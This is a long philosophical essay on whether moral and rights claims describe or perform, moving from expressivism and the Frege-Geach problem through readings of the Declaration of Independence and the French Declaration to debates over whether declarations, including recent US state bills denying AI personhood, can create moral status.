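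It isn't clear, though, that a fractured sensibility is a mistake in logic. The philosopher Mark van Roojen argued this in 1996 by comparing two arguments. Suppose we replace the first premise in our example with "It is wrong to disapprove of unfair scoring without disapproving of selling the score." On Blackburn's account, this expresses the same attitude as the "if" sentence, so the new argument should be just as valid, but it isn't. Someone who accepts its premises and won't condemn the selling fails to live up to her own standards, like a person who thinks lying is wrong and lies anyway, but she hasn't contradicted herself. Schroeder thinks this defeats Blackburn's approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* (2023) allows that expressivists could avoid the problem by being stricter about what it takes for a sentence to express an attitude.

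Expressivists need more than a minimal view of truth to explain the "if" clause about the scores, though some philosophers in the 1990s hoped that view would be enough. On a minimal view, to say that "Selling the score is wrong" is true is only to say that selling the score is wrong. Expressivists can say that too, and these philosophers thought logic might need no more. Jamie Dreier argued against them with an invented word. Suppose people who used to get Bob's attention by shouting "Hiyo, Bob!" start saying "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence has the grammar of a statement, and we can stipulate that "if" works with it in the normal way. We still wouldn't know what someone meant by "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about".

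The American philosopher Allan Gibbard's norm-expressivism came much closer to an ordinary logic. In his view, someone who calls an action wrong expresses acceptance of norms under which it makes sense to feel guilty for doing it, or angry with others who do it. He represents judgments by pairing each complete way the world might be with each complete set of norms. Making a judgment means ruling out some of these pairs.

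If we hold the facts about the scoring firm fixed, norms can forbid both the unfair scoring and the selling, only the scoring, only the selling, or neither. The first premise rules out norms that forbid only the scoring, and the second rules out those that forbid only the selling and those that forbid neither. The remaining norms forbid both, so anyone who accepts the premises has already ruled out everything the conclusion rules out. In symbols, let *S* be the set of pairs on which the scoring is wrong and *T* the set on which the selling is wrong. The content of the "if" sentence is (not-*S*) ∪ *T*, whose overlap with *S* lies inside *T*, and the word "wrong" makes the same contribution in each sentence.

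However, realists can also use Gibbard's pairs, since the norms in each pair could represent somebody's beliefs about the moral facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The pairs show what the logic of moral judgments might look like without establishing that the judgments are attitudes.

### The trouble with "not"

Since the 1990s, expressivists have had even more difficulty with "not" than with "if". Nicholas Unwin showed why by counting the places where a "not" can go in a report of what someone thinks. The table applies his method to what a person called Mia thinks about the sale of the scores. Its last column follows a repair that Schroeder tried out in *Being For* (2008).

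| What Mia thinks | As disapproval | On Schroeder's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mia thinks that selling is wrong. | Mia disapproves of selling. | Mia is for blaming people for selling. |
| Mia doesn't think that selling is wrong. | Mia doesn't disapprove of selling. | Mia is not for blaming people for selling. |
| Mia thinks that not selling is wrong. | Mia disapproves of not selling. | Mia is for blaming people for not selling. |
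| Mia thinks that selling is not wrong. | ? | Mia is for not blaming people for selling. |

If Mia thinks selling is not wrong, she does more than fail to disapprove of it, since she would also fail to disapprove if she had never considered the matter. She need not approve of it either, because she may think it is merely acceptable.

Schroeder has a short proof that "Selling is not wrong" can't express disapproval of some other act. Suppose it does, and call the act *x*. Expressivists explain why the sentence contradicts "Selling is wrong" by saying that disapproving of both *x* and selling is like believing two inconsistent things, which means that nobody can both do *x* and sell. By the same reasoning, "Not selling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act *y*, and nobody can both do *y* and not sell. It follows that nobody can do both *x* and *y*, so the two "not wrong" sentences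 should contradict each other. But both are true when selling is optional, as it is with an old bicycle.

Most expressivists, including Blackburn and Gibbard, respond by adding a new attitude, something like tolerance, that clashes with disapproval. Critics object that this names what is missing without explaining it. The same problem arises with "and", "possibly" and the past tense, and expressivists who add a new attitude for each case need thousands of them.

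Schroeder's repair needs only one attitude, being for something, and it can account for every placement of "not". People join moral and factual sentences with words such as "or", so the factual ones need the same treatment, with the odd result that believing that grass is green becomes being for proceeding as if grass is green. Non-cognitivists had set out to separate moral talk from factual talk, but on this account both express the same kind of attitude. Schroeder doubted that the repair would extend to tense or to words such as "possibly".

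### Hybrid views and the state of the debate

Hybrid theorists hold that a moral sentence both describes something and expresses an attitude. One model is an insult such as Stevenson's "old maid", which describes a woman as older and unmarried and also conveys contempt. The descriptive part keeps its meaning after "if" and "not", so it can explain the logic of moral arguments, while the attitude explains the link between moral judgment and motivation.

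Hybrid theorists disagree about whether the descriptive part depends on the speaker. Some say it does. If Mia disapproves of exactly the things that cause suffering, then "wrong" means "causes suffering" when she says it. But if her attitudes changed between one premise and the next, the word would change its meaning after all. Listeners who didn't know her attitudes also wouldn't know what she had said. Others make the descriptive part the same for everyone. This avoids both problems, but they then have to say which property all speakers are describing, which is close to the question non-cognitivists hoped to avoid.

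The comparison with insults is also imperfect. Someone who says "Tom thinks she's an old maid" seems to share the contempt, while someone who says "Tom thinks selling the scores is wrong" conveys only Tom's attitude.

In 2023 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described the debate as still vigorous, with no agreement even on what the problem is. Some philosophers think expressivists must show that moral arguments are valid, while others ask them only to explain why people reason as they do. Geach seems to have refuted the simple theory that calling something wrong just means condemning it. More sophisticated versions survive, but nobody has given a complete account of how moral sentences get their meaning without describing anything. A political argument that relies on non-cognitivism, like Hu's on the strong reading, needs such an account too.

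### Asserting is also an act

Realists can explain the argument about the scores more simply. Asserting is an act, as Austin found, and people can condemn something by asserting that it is wrong. Geach accepted that asserting that something is bad is an act of condemnation, but he argued that the assertion is still a proposition. So someone who says "Selling the score is wrong" can be both describing the sale and condemning it. When she puts the same words after "if", they keep their meaning, but she doesn't condemn anything. A realist can even hold that wrongness is a property nobody can attribute to an action without condemning it.

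This doesn't prove realism. A cognitivist who thinks all moral beliefs are false can give the same account of what the sentences mean. Realists still face the worries about strange properties and motivation, and they have to explain why two actions can't differ in wrongness unless they differ in some other way. Hare explained this easily by saying that a person who condemns one action but not another just like it is inconsistent. A realist needs some account of how moral properties depend on ordinary ones. Stevenson wrote "I can only answer that I do not understand" in reply to imagined critics who wanted moral judgments to reveal a special kind of truth.

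But we need only the distinction between what a sentence means and how people use it to assess Hu's claim. Stevenson drew this distinction as firmly as his critics did. In one of his examples, a man tells a visiting neighbour, "I am loaded down with work." He may be passing on news, dropping a hint or asking for sympathy. Stevenson thought the idea of meaning would be useless if the meaning changed with each of these purposes.

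Hu's premise is that people always use ethical principles as speech acts, and so insist on a political end. This is a claim about how people use principles, so the Frege-Geach problem does not threaten it. Solving the problem would not support the claim either, because the evidence has to come from who states principles, to whom and on what occasions.

Even the claim that moral sentences are never descriptive could be about how people use them rather than what they mean. Hermeneutic fictionalists hold that moral sentences mean what realists think they mean, but that people who utter them, much like storytellers, aren't expressing beliefs. On this view, the argument about the scores is valid in the ordinary way. Fictionalists still have to explain why people reason so carefully with sentences they don't use to say what they believe.

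"Always" is too strong, and "usually, when they publish them" would be easier to defend. A Microsoft engineer who hasn't decided what she thinks of the company's fairness principle can say, "If AI systems should treat all people fairly, we should stop using this lending model." She uses the principle in her reasoning without insisting on it.

Critics also need words to keep their meaning when speakers use them for different purposes. Amnesty International used Google's pledge on human rights to draw a conclusion about censored search that Google had not drawn. If "human rights" had meant one thing when Google used it to improve its image and another when Amnesty used it to stop the project, Amnesty's argument would have been invalid, like the one about feathers.

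## What does a declaration of rights do?

People have argued for 250 years over the sentence "all men are created equal", and much of the argument has been about what kind of speech act it is. The Continental Congress, which represented thirteen of Britain's American colonies, put it near the start of the Declaration of Independence in July 1776. Congress then listed its complaints against King George III and ended by declaring the colonies independent. In Searle's terms, the complaints are assertives and the ending is a declaration. The sentence about equality is harder to classify, because Congress offered it as a "self-evident" truth, but many of the colonists owned slaves, so it didn't describe how people in the colonies lived.

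### A false report

Some critics took the sentence as a report anyway and easily refuted it. One of the first was the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The chapter *Nonsense upon Stilts* recounts that he was then helping a friend, the lawyer John Lind, with pamphlets supporting the British government. In *A Short Review of the Declaration* (1776), Bentham sarcastically credited Congress with discovering that a newborn child has as much natural power as its parent and as much political power as a magistrate. Congress had also called the rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness unalienable, meaning that nobody can lose them or give them up. Bentham replied that every government overrides at least one of these rights whenever it acts, and that on the Americans' principle nobody could stop a thief from stealing.

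Tories in Britain and Loyalists in America shared Bentham's scorn and dismissed the Declaration as empty propaganda, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *That Audacious Paper* (2025). But Bentham also accused the Americans of hypocrisy, because they had invaded Canada and were locking up neighbours merely on suspicion of disloyalty to the cause. This charge is hard to reconcile with his first one, because being mistaken about the world doesn't make someone a hypocrite. Bentham could call the Americans hypocrites only by treating their words as a rule they had set for themselves.

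In the 1790s Bentham attacked the French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, which the National Assembly adopted in 1789. Its first article states that men are born and remain free and equal in rights. Bentham replied that this was true of "not a single man", since everyone starts life in complete subjection to their parents. The second article refers to "natural and imprescriptible" rights, meaning natural rights that no government can cancel. In the essay excerpted as *Critique of the Doctrine of Inalienable, Natural Rights*, he called natural rights "simple nonsense" and natural and imprescriptible rights "nonsense upon stilts".

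Bentham backed his abuse with an argument that rights exist only where a government makes laws and people obey them. People without a government are insecure and have good reason to wish for rights, but he insisted that a reason for wishing for a right is not the right itself, just as "hunger is not bread". On his view, as *Jeremy Bentham's 'Nonsense upon Stilts'* (2003) explains it, talk of natural rights reflects only the desires of the people who use it. Ayer later said something close to this about all moral language, but Bentham didn't go that far. He accepted rights as moral claims if they rested on the principle of utility, which judges things by how much happiness they produce. A declaration that openly presented human rights as moral claims would have been compatible with his position. He objected mainly to people who present a moral claim as a fact about nature or as a law already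 in force.

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and a defender of slavery, made some of the same objections in June 1848 while opposing a bill to organise the Oregon territory without slavery. In *Excerpt of John C. Calhoun's Speech on Oregon Bill*, he starts with a popular version of the sentence, that all men are born free and equal, and finds "not a word of truth in it". He argues that infants are born, not men, and that infants are neither free nor equal. He thinks the Declaration's own wording is no better, since according to the Bible only two people were created, and one was subordinate to the other.

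Calhoun was pedantic about the sentence because he thought it did harm. He complained that it "lay dormant" for a long time and then began to produce "poisonous fruits". He said it had led its author, Thomas Jefferson, to think that Black people were as entitled to liberty as white people, and so to propose banning slavery northwest of the Ohio River. Calhoun believed that liberty is a reward for peoples who have developed the intelligence and virtue to use it. No fact about infants supports this rival moral view. Jefferson could have agreed that babies are helpless and still denied that anyone is entitled to own them as adults.

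Bentham also thought the French Declaration was dangerous because it justified one insurrection and so invited more. A conference paper, *What Are The 'Anarchical Fallacies' Jeremy Bentham Discovered?* (1998), objects that he offered no evidence for this, and that the right to resist oppression in the Declaration's second article could cover nonviolent protest. It also defends the Declaration as a manifesto of aspirations rather than an argument. But the Assembly wrote that men *are* born free and equal in rights, so anyone who denies that this describes how people live should explain what it does instead.

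### A standard for later use

Abraham Lincoln discussed the purpose of the words "all men are created equal" in the Declaration of Independence in a speech in Springfield, Illinois, on 26 June 1857, printed in the *Collected Works of Abraham Lincoln* (1953). The Supreme Court had recently ruled in the Dred Scott case that Black people couldn't sue in federal courts and that Congress couldn't ban slavery in the territories. Chief Justice Roger Taney admitted that the words of the Declaration seemed to cover "the whole human family". But he and Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois argued that the signers can't have meant to include Black people, because they didn't immediately make them the equals of white people. Lincoln replied that the signers hadn't made all white people equal to one another either.

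According to Lincoln, the signers thought people were equal in having certain rights, not in every respect. They meant to declare the right so that enforcement could follow when circumstances allowed. They weren't asserting "the obvious untruth" that everyone already enjoyed that equality, or about to grant it, since they "had no power to confer such a boon". They meant the sentence as "a standard maxim for free society", which people would keep working towards even if they never fully lived up to it.

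On this reading, slavery doesn't make the sentence false. It counts against the society that allows it, just as a wrong purchase counts against Searle's shopper and not his list. The sentence isn't a declaration in Searle's sense either, because the signers couldn't make people equal in practice by saying so. But Lincoln did think they were asserting that everyone has these rights, and he thought this was true. Treating a principle as a standard therefore doesn't require non-cognitivism.

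Lincoln and Calhoun agreed that Congress hadn't needed the sentence to justify leaving Britain. Calhoun concluded that including it was a mistake, while Lincoln concluded that its authors had put it there "for future use" against tyrants. Lincoln had little evidence that they planned this. Congress even passed up a chance to apply the sentence when it cut Jefferson's complaint about the king's part in the slave trade from the draft. *Re-Reading the Declaration of Independence as Perlocutionary Performative* cites the historian Garry Wills, who argues that Congress cut the complaint because the slave trade didn't violate the colonists' own rights as Englishmen. Still, people can use a general sentence as a standard even if its authors never intended them to.

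People can also use a declaration of rights to ask for more than its defenders want. In the same speech, Lincoln favoured separating the races and sending Black Americans to Africa. He said that a Black woman was not his equal in some respects, but that she was anyone's equal in her right to eat the bread she earned. Later campaigners applied the same sentence to voting and schooling.

Douglas had another way to clear the signers of hypocrisy. He said they were speaking only of white people, and meant that British subjects in America were equal to British subjects in Britain. In his account, they had adopted the Declaration to justify independence in the eyes of the civilised world. Lincoln asked his audience to read the sentence aloud with that meaning on the Fourth of July. It would leave out the French, the Germans and every other white foreigner, and he reckoned that half his listeners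 weren't descended from anyone it covered. He added that if the Declaration was only meant to justify independence, it had been useless since the end of the war of independence, like "old wadding left to rot on the battle-field".

This is an early case of redefinition. Calhoun rejected the principle openly, but Douglas still honoured the Declaration while giving it a meaning that no American slaveholder could violate. Douglas would have said that he was restoring the original meaning and that Lincoln was changing it, and the signers' conduct is some evidence for him. But if people's conduct settled what their principles meant, nobody could ever break their principles. Taney's admission about the wording also counts against Douglas, as does a dissenting judge's finding, which Lincoln quoted, that free Black men could vote in five of the thirteen states when Americans adopted the Constitution.

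### An unpaid debt

Opponents of change can exploit Lincoln's reading. If enforcement only has to follow "as fast as circumstances should permit", people in power can always say that circumstances don't permit it yet. At the March on Washington on 28 August 1963, Martin Luther King made that excuse harder to use by describing the founders' promise as a debt. In *I Have a Dream* (1963), he told the crowd that they had come to the capital "to cash a check" and that the founders had signed "a promissory note to which every American was to fall heir". In the extract in the National Constitution Center's *I Have a Dream*, he adds that America has defaulted on the note and given Black Americans a bad check, marked "insufficient funds". King's adviser Clarence Jones had suggested the comparison, according to the King Institute's *I Have a Dream*.

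A promissory note is a written promise to pay. Someone who falls short of a standard may be doing their best, but a debtor who misses a payment is in default. A creditor who demands payment isn't asking for a favour. The comparison also holds despite the signers' hypocrisy. In Austin's view, a promise made in bad faith is still a promise, so the slaveholders among the signers would have bound themselves even if they never intended to keep it.

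King's comparison of the Declaration to a promissory note, taken literally, doesn't fully fit what Congress did in 1776. Saying that all men are created equal is not in itself a promise to do anything, and the signers had been dead for more than a century when King spoke. He partly avoided these problems by making America the debtor, much as a state still owes money that earlier governments borrowed, and by counting the Constitution as part of the note. He also had to say who was owed the money. His aside "yes, Black men as well as white men" sides with Lincoln against Douglas on whether "all men" included Black men, which the comparison can't settle. A promise also can't be the whole basis of the complaint, because segregation would have been just as wrong in a country whose founders had promised nothing.

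Christine Fauré (1992), in *Le statut du serment et de la promesse dans la déclaration*, accepts Bentham's view that the French Declaration describes nothing real, but uses Austin to argue that the Assembly was doing something close to taking an oath and making a promise. The deputies declared the rights "in the presence and under the auspices" of the Supreme Being, which makes God a witness, as in an oath. They had sworn an actual oath on 20 June 1789, when they were locked out of their meeting hall, moved to a nearby tennis court and vowed not to separate until France had a constitution. Fauré argues that they used these familiar forms so that people would understand and accept a kind of document that was new to France.

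The oath explains how the deputies could bind themselves, but they may also have been describing rights that already existed. They wrote that the Assembly "recognises and declares" the rights, and people can only recognise something that exists. The text also took a long time to acquire the force of law. Fauré quotes the jurist Raymond Carré de Malberg, who called it a declaration of principle only, with no rules that a judge could apply. France affirmed the declaration's supremacy only with the constitution of 1946 and, above all, the later introduction of constitutional review.

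### Who signed the Declaration?

In a 1976 lecture at the University of Virginia, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida raised a puzzle about the American Declaration of Independence, which Daniel Matthews sets out in Critical Legal Thinking's *Declarations of Independence* (2013). The signers claimed to act "by the authority of the good people" of the colonies. But until the colonies were independent, there was no American people, only British subjects, so nobody could give the signers that authority. Derrida concluded that "The signature invents the signer."

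This is a problem for Austin's theory. If the signing brought the American people into existence, nobody had chosen the signers to speak for them, and the Declaration should have misfired like the christening in the shipyard. But if the people already existed and were free, the signers were only reporting that. Derrida thought that readers can't settle whether the text is a statement or a performative, and that its force depends on this uncertainty.

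Bentham wrote in 1776 that it was one thing for the Americans to say their connection with Britain was dissolved and "another to dissolve it". In Austin's terms, Bentham thought the Declaration had misfired.

Part of the puzzle goes away if people can authorize an act after it is done. Suppose a woman agrees to buy a house on behalf of a friend who hasn't asked her to. The deal doesn't bind the friend, but if he accepts it the next day, it can count as his from the start. In much the same way, Americans who fought for the new states and obeyed their governments accepted what the signers had done in their name. Critical Legal Thinking also describes the people's authority as coming afterwards, and adds that no later moment settles for good who "the people" are. Douglas, Lincoln and King were still arguing about that long after independence was secure.

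The same mixture appears in the words that introduce the sentence about equality, "We hold these truths to be self-evident". Austin listed "hold" among the verbs that are partly constative and partly performative. The signers were agreeing on some principles and also claiming that the principles were true whether or not anyone agreed. In *Declarations of Independence*, Honig (1991) argues that the philosopher Hannah Arendt dismissed this claim to truth too easily, and that Derrida better understood why founders need such a claim but can't fully support it.

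*Re-Reading the Declaration of Independence as Perlocutionary Performative* replies to Derrida that the Declaration's founding force is perlocutionary, meaning that it lies in the words' effect on readers. The paper accepts that the Declaration helped to create a people, but holds that readers had to take part and were free to refuse. Some of the history in the paper supports this. Congress had already voted for separation in a different document, so it didn't need the Declaration to make independence official. The historian Carl Becker thought that Congress was partly pleading with ordinary Americans, who didn't yet share its ideas, though other historians think the ideas were already common. David Armitage has suggested that Congress was also signalling to France that the colonies were open for business. Loyalists did refuse, and Lind and Thomas Hutchinson disputed the charges against the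 king and denied that independence would follow even if they were true.

The reply explains how a declaration could found a country without any authority behind it, but it is less helpful for understanding the sentence about equality. Austin treated perlocutionary effects, the effects an utterance has on its audience, separately, partly because almost any utterance can have almost any effect and authors are bad at predicting them. Bentham expected the Declaration to unite Britain against the rebels. We have to consider what the words about equality mean to explain why later campaigners quoted them and not the complaints about customs officers.

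### An ethical demand

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that a declaration of human rights expresses an ethical demand. Someone who declares a right not to be tortured asserts that freedom from torture is important for everyone and demands that other people act accordingly. She isn't saying that nobody is tortured, or that a court will stop it. Would-be torturers have what Kant called a perfect obligation to refrain, while everyone else has a less exact duty to consider what they can reasonably do to prevent torture.

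In Searle's terms, this combines an assertive with a directive. It also explains where Bentham went wrong. He compared declared rights with legislated rights and found that the declared ones had no legal force. Sen thinks he should have compared them with his own utilitarianism. Utilitarians demand that people take everyone's happiness into account, and nobody objects that this demand isn't a statute. Bentham called a right "the child of law". Sen, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, suggests that some rights are parents of law, because people who accept them pass laws to protect them. If so, hungry people who claim a right to food are saying that others have a reason to help them get it, and are not confusing hunger with bread.

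Sen thinks that a freedom people demand can be a human right only if it is important enough and other people can do something about it. He thinks freedom from assault and access to medical care for a serious illness can plausibly meet both conditions. Freedom from phone calls by neighbours one detests isn't important enough. Tranquillity may be extremely important to someone, but other people can do too little to provide it. Anyone who declares a right also presumes that the claim would survive open and informed scrutiny.

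People can have a right even if nobody can fully guarantee it. In the New Republic article *The Power of a Declaration*, which marks sixty years since the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, Sen points out that no government can prevent every murder. If people had only the rights that someone could guarantee, they wouldn't even have a right to life.

The less exact duties are the weakest part of the account. If everyone must consider what they can reasonably do about torture, it is hard to show that anyone has failed to do so. King's comparison with a debt is better here because he names a debtor. Sen replies that these duties are still more than optional charity, and that a theory can leave some disputes about them open.

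Sen also thinks that monitoring, public discussion and advocacy can advance a right, as laws can. One of his examples is Pakistan's Human Rights Commission, which lacked the legal standing of its Indian and South African counterparts. The New Republic article credits the commission with identifying and resisting abuses through the press and the courts.

Sen's reading best explains how people have used declarations to demand change. If a declaration only reported facts, it would have been useless to opponents of slavery, since the existence of slaves would have refuted it. If it were a promise, it would help only against those who made or inherited it, yet people all over the world have used the Universal Declaration against governments of every kind. Sen mentions campaigns against military rule in Latin America, against American detention without trial and in support of ill-treated women.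 He reports that Iranian police raided a human rights centre in Tehran during its celebration of the sixtieth anniversary. These examples are evidence that people invoke declarations and that some governments fear them, but do not show that the declarations caused any particular reform. Historians dispute what happened to human rights once powerful states took them up.

Sen's reading is close to Lincoln's, but Sen makes the demand explicit and specifies who must meet it. His reading also supports only half of Hu's claim that political efforts are always aspirational and never descriptive. People who quote a declaration of rights are usually insisting on a political end, and they aren't describing present conditions. But they are also asserting that somebody is entitled to something, which Calhoun denied about enslaved people. Without that assertion, an abolitionist could have told him that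 she wanted a different society, but not that he was wrong.

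## Can declaring that something has moral status give it that status?

Lincoln thought the signers of the Declaration of Independence could not make people equal in practice by saying so. In 2023 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh proposed that people help to create something more basic, moral status, by talking about it. Something has moral status if we ought to take account of it for its own sake. Most people think a dog has moral status and a hammer doesn't. Coeckelbergh was mainly interested in robots and AI systems, and he took much of his proposal from John Searle's account of how money works.

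### How paper becomes money

A twenty-euro note buys lunch only because people accept it as money, whereas a pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle calls the note's function a status function, one that a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. His formula is "X counts as Y in context C". Status functions carry what he calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. For example, a tenant has a reason to pay her rent even if she would rather spend the money on a holiday.

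Searle argues that people create status functions through declarations, in which saying that something is so makes it so. One example is the sentence on American banknotes, "This note is legal tender for all debts public and private". A declaration can also be implicit. If colleagues keep saying that they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives, she may become the boss without being formally appointed.

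Critics doubt that declarations create every institution, because many institutions seem to have developed gradually without anyone intending to create them. The need for collective acceptance matters more for Coeckelbergh's purposes. A child who writes "legal tender" on a sheet of paper hasn't created money, because nobody accepts the paper as money.

Searle counts human rights as status functions too. They are unusual because people have them simply for being human, not through an institution such as marriage or a university. He thinks this idea emerged in its present form only in the European Enlightenment. But he thinks justifying a human right takes both a theory of human nature and a theory of what is valuable. He argues that people have a right to free speech because speaking is essential to a full human life and worth protecting. A tendency to violence may be just as natural, but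 it gives nobody a right to be violent. So even for Searle, collective acceptance doesn't explain why people *should* recognise a right.

### Coeckelbergh's two versions

Coeckelbergh argues that people who say "refugees have human rights" are granting refugees a status and pressing others to respect it, as well as describing them. He borrows from Judith Butler, who argues that people create gender by repeating certain acts. He concludes that human rights also mean little unless people keep affirming them in particular cases.

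He distinguishes a weak version of his view from a strong one. On the weak version, talk about moral status creates a social fact about whom a community recognises and protects, which leaves open whether the community is right. On the strong version, moral status consists entirely of such social facts, so there is no further question of whether the community is right. A moral realist can accept only the weak version.

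Coeckelbergh doubts that anyone can accept the weak version without the strong one. He argues that we know about moral status only through language, and that someone who insists that humans *really* have rights is performing a speech act. Neither point establishes the strong version. Doctors also need language to discuss tumours, but tumours don't depend on what doctors say. And a speech act can be true, like Austin's warning about the bull.

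He also argues that disputes about robots would be calmer if they were only about the truth. He cites the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who criticised him on Twitter for co-writing a paper that discussed the robot Sophia's "citizenship" and not its "honorary citizenship". Bryson may well have wanted to change how people talk about robots. But people also quarrel bitterly about questions that have a factual answer, such as whether vaccines are safe.

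Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, give a different reason for doubting the realist picture. They argue that people first decide who counts and then "find" the properties that seem to justify the decision, so that properties are "the outcome and not the starting point". Some evidence suggests that people do judge machines by how they look and behave. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,163 participants, whose moral consideration for an AI depended on whether it had a body, acted helpfully, made its own decisions and expressed emotion. The paper takes this to support a relational account of moral standing. However, the experiment measured which systems people are inclined to care about, and they could be wrong about which ones deserve moral consideration.

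*The second half of harness design* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from Searle. It suggests that people who work alongside AI agents may settle how to treat them before anyone knows whether the agents have experiences, but it denies that social recognition necessarily confers moral status.

### Gorr's dilemma

The philosopher Miriam Gorr replied to Coeckelbergh in *Is Moral Status Done with Words?* (2024). She reads him as holding that every claim about moral status is a declaration, and that a successful declaration makes the claimed status an institutional fact.

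Gorr argues that one person's declaration that something has moral status will probably fail, because it doesn't fit the conventions of moral discussion. The chair of a meeting can close it by declaring it closed, but a dinner guest who declares that the host's robot has moral status holds no office that would give the robot that status. If nearly everyone already recognises the robot's status, Gorr thinks declarations are neither necessary nor plausible as an explanation of the agreement. People might have come to agree because they had spent time with robots or heard a good argument.

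Coeckelbergh could answer that he never relied on a single declaration, and that people might give robots moral status through many small remarks, just as Sally's colleagues made her the boss. But this works for Sally because being the boss largely consists in being treated as the boss. The dispute is over whether the same is true of moral status.

Gorr also objects that the performative view leaves no room for meaningful moral disagreement. If one person declares that fish have moral status and another declares that they don't, they are like two people who each claim to be chairing a meeting, and neither is mistaken about fish. Gorr instead treats such claims as assertions, so the two people contradict each other, and evidence about whether fish feel pain could help settle who is right. Coeckelbergh thinks the uncertainty about fish makes it more useful to notice what we do with our words,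 but it also seems a good reason to look for that evidence.

Someone who treats moral claims as assertions can still recognize their political effects. Coeckelbergh himself points out that Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* changed how many readers thought about their food. Singer argued that animals have moral status because they can suffer, and presumably the book changed readers' minds because they came to believe him.

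Gorr's dilemma is an objection to the idea that declarations create moral status. A supporter of the strong version could drop that idea and say that collective acceptance creates moral status, however that acceptance comes about. This claim should be tested on cases where people with power accepted a view about moral status and made it law.

### What lawmakers declare about AI

Unlike the dinner guest, a legislature has the authority to make almost anything a legal person. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* mentions that ships once had formal legal status, and retells the probably false story that the emperor Caligula made his horse a consul. Corporations are the familiar example, and the law professor Michael Froomkin says in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that we treat them as persons because it is convenient for making contracts and owning property.

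Several American states, beginning with Idaho, have used this power to deny AI legal personhood. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. It defines legal personhood as a set of legal rights and obligations, so denying it to something implies nothing about whether that thing has a mind. The ban also covers weather, plants and nonhuman animals, and it doesn't imply that chimpanzees can't suffer. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged the law in court, calling it vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

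SAN reports that North Dakota has a similar law, and Tennessee followed in April 2026. The Tennessee bill's sponsors pointed to robots serving as chief executives and chatbots running for office, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the original bill also defined "life" and "natural person". Legislators cut it down to a clarification that "person" in the state's code does not include AI or any machine. The bill tracker FastDemocracy records votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6. Tennessee's legislators had the authority to define "person" in their own code, so this declaration does what they wanted.

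Under Ohio's more ambitious proposal, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, AI systems "are declared to be nonsentient entities", and the state may not consider them conscious. The bill would also stop them from marrying, owning property or running companies. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission summarises the declaration as applying "for all legal purposes". It could succeed as an instruction to judges, who would have to treat every AI system as nonsentient. But legislators can't make a system nonsentient by voting. If they declared that lobsters feel no pain, that might keep evidence about lobsters out of court, but it wouldn't change whether lobsters feel pain.

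The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, seems to want more than an instruction to judges. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports him saying that the bill was meant to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient", and that a donkey's ability to speak wouldn't make it human. If he is right about the donkey, what a donkey is doesn't depend on what anyone says, including the legislature.

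Claggett's main purpose is to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming a machine. He doesn't need a claim about sentience for that, since the law can make owners pay for dog bites even though dogs are sentient. Under another clause in the bill, which suits his purpose better, labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not by itself reduce an owner's or developer's liability.

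Many philosophers treat sentience as the most plausible basis for moral status, but *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a nonsentient AI could in principle be a person in the political sense used by the philosopher John Rawls. It would need a sense of justice and its own conception of what is good. If that argument is sound, Ohio's declaration of nonsentience could be true of a system that still had moral status.

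The bill had its third committee hearing in November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. A year later, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that lawmakers from both parties were still trying to pass some AI rules before their December deadline.

Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard proposed a ban on legal personhood for AI and defended it with the Declaration of Independence, on the principle that rights "do not come from government" but from a Creator (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards*, 2026). On that principle, his bill could determine only which *legal* rights a machine has. It passed the House and stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A Kentucky legislator has since announced a similar bill, which would also stop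 people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

### People declared to be property

Before the Civil War, the law in the American South treated enslaved people as property that owners could buy, sell and leave to their heirs. This was a powerful status function. An owner could call on officials to return a woman who had escaped, and the officials recognised a duty to do it. If someone had told her that she wasn't legally property because slavery was wrong, the claim would have been false, and relying on it would have been dangerous.

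On the strong version of Coeckelbergh's view, the social acceptance that made an enslaved woman property could also have deprived her of moral status. An abolitionist who said that she mattered as much as her owner would then have been mistaken until enough people agreed. Coeckelbergh tries to avoid this result by pointing out that anyone who denied some humans moral status today would probably be ignored, because the claim no longer makes sense to people. But a community of slaveholders would probably have ignored the abolitionist for the same reason. Coeckelbergh concedes that majorities aren't always right, but if moral status consists only of social facts, it is hard to see what the slaveholders could have been wrong about.

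Enslaved people resisted their status, but slavery operated for generations without their agreement, so a status function doesn't need everyone's acceptance. This answers a defender who says that the acceptance wasn't collective because enslaved people never shared it. If she says instead that their refusal *should* have counted, she is assuming that they already mattered, whatever the law declared.

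Molly Brigid Flynn offers a way to keep Searle's theory and make sense of dissenters. She argues that institutions often depend on assertive beliefs that justify them as well as declarative beliefs that create them. Calhoun's claim that only some peoples had earned liberty is one such justification. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could fairly say that slaveholders had decided who counted and then looked for traits to justify the decision. An abolitionist could admit that the law made people property and still argue that the justification was false.

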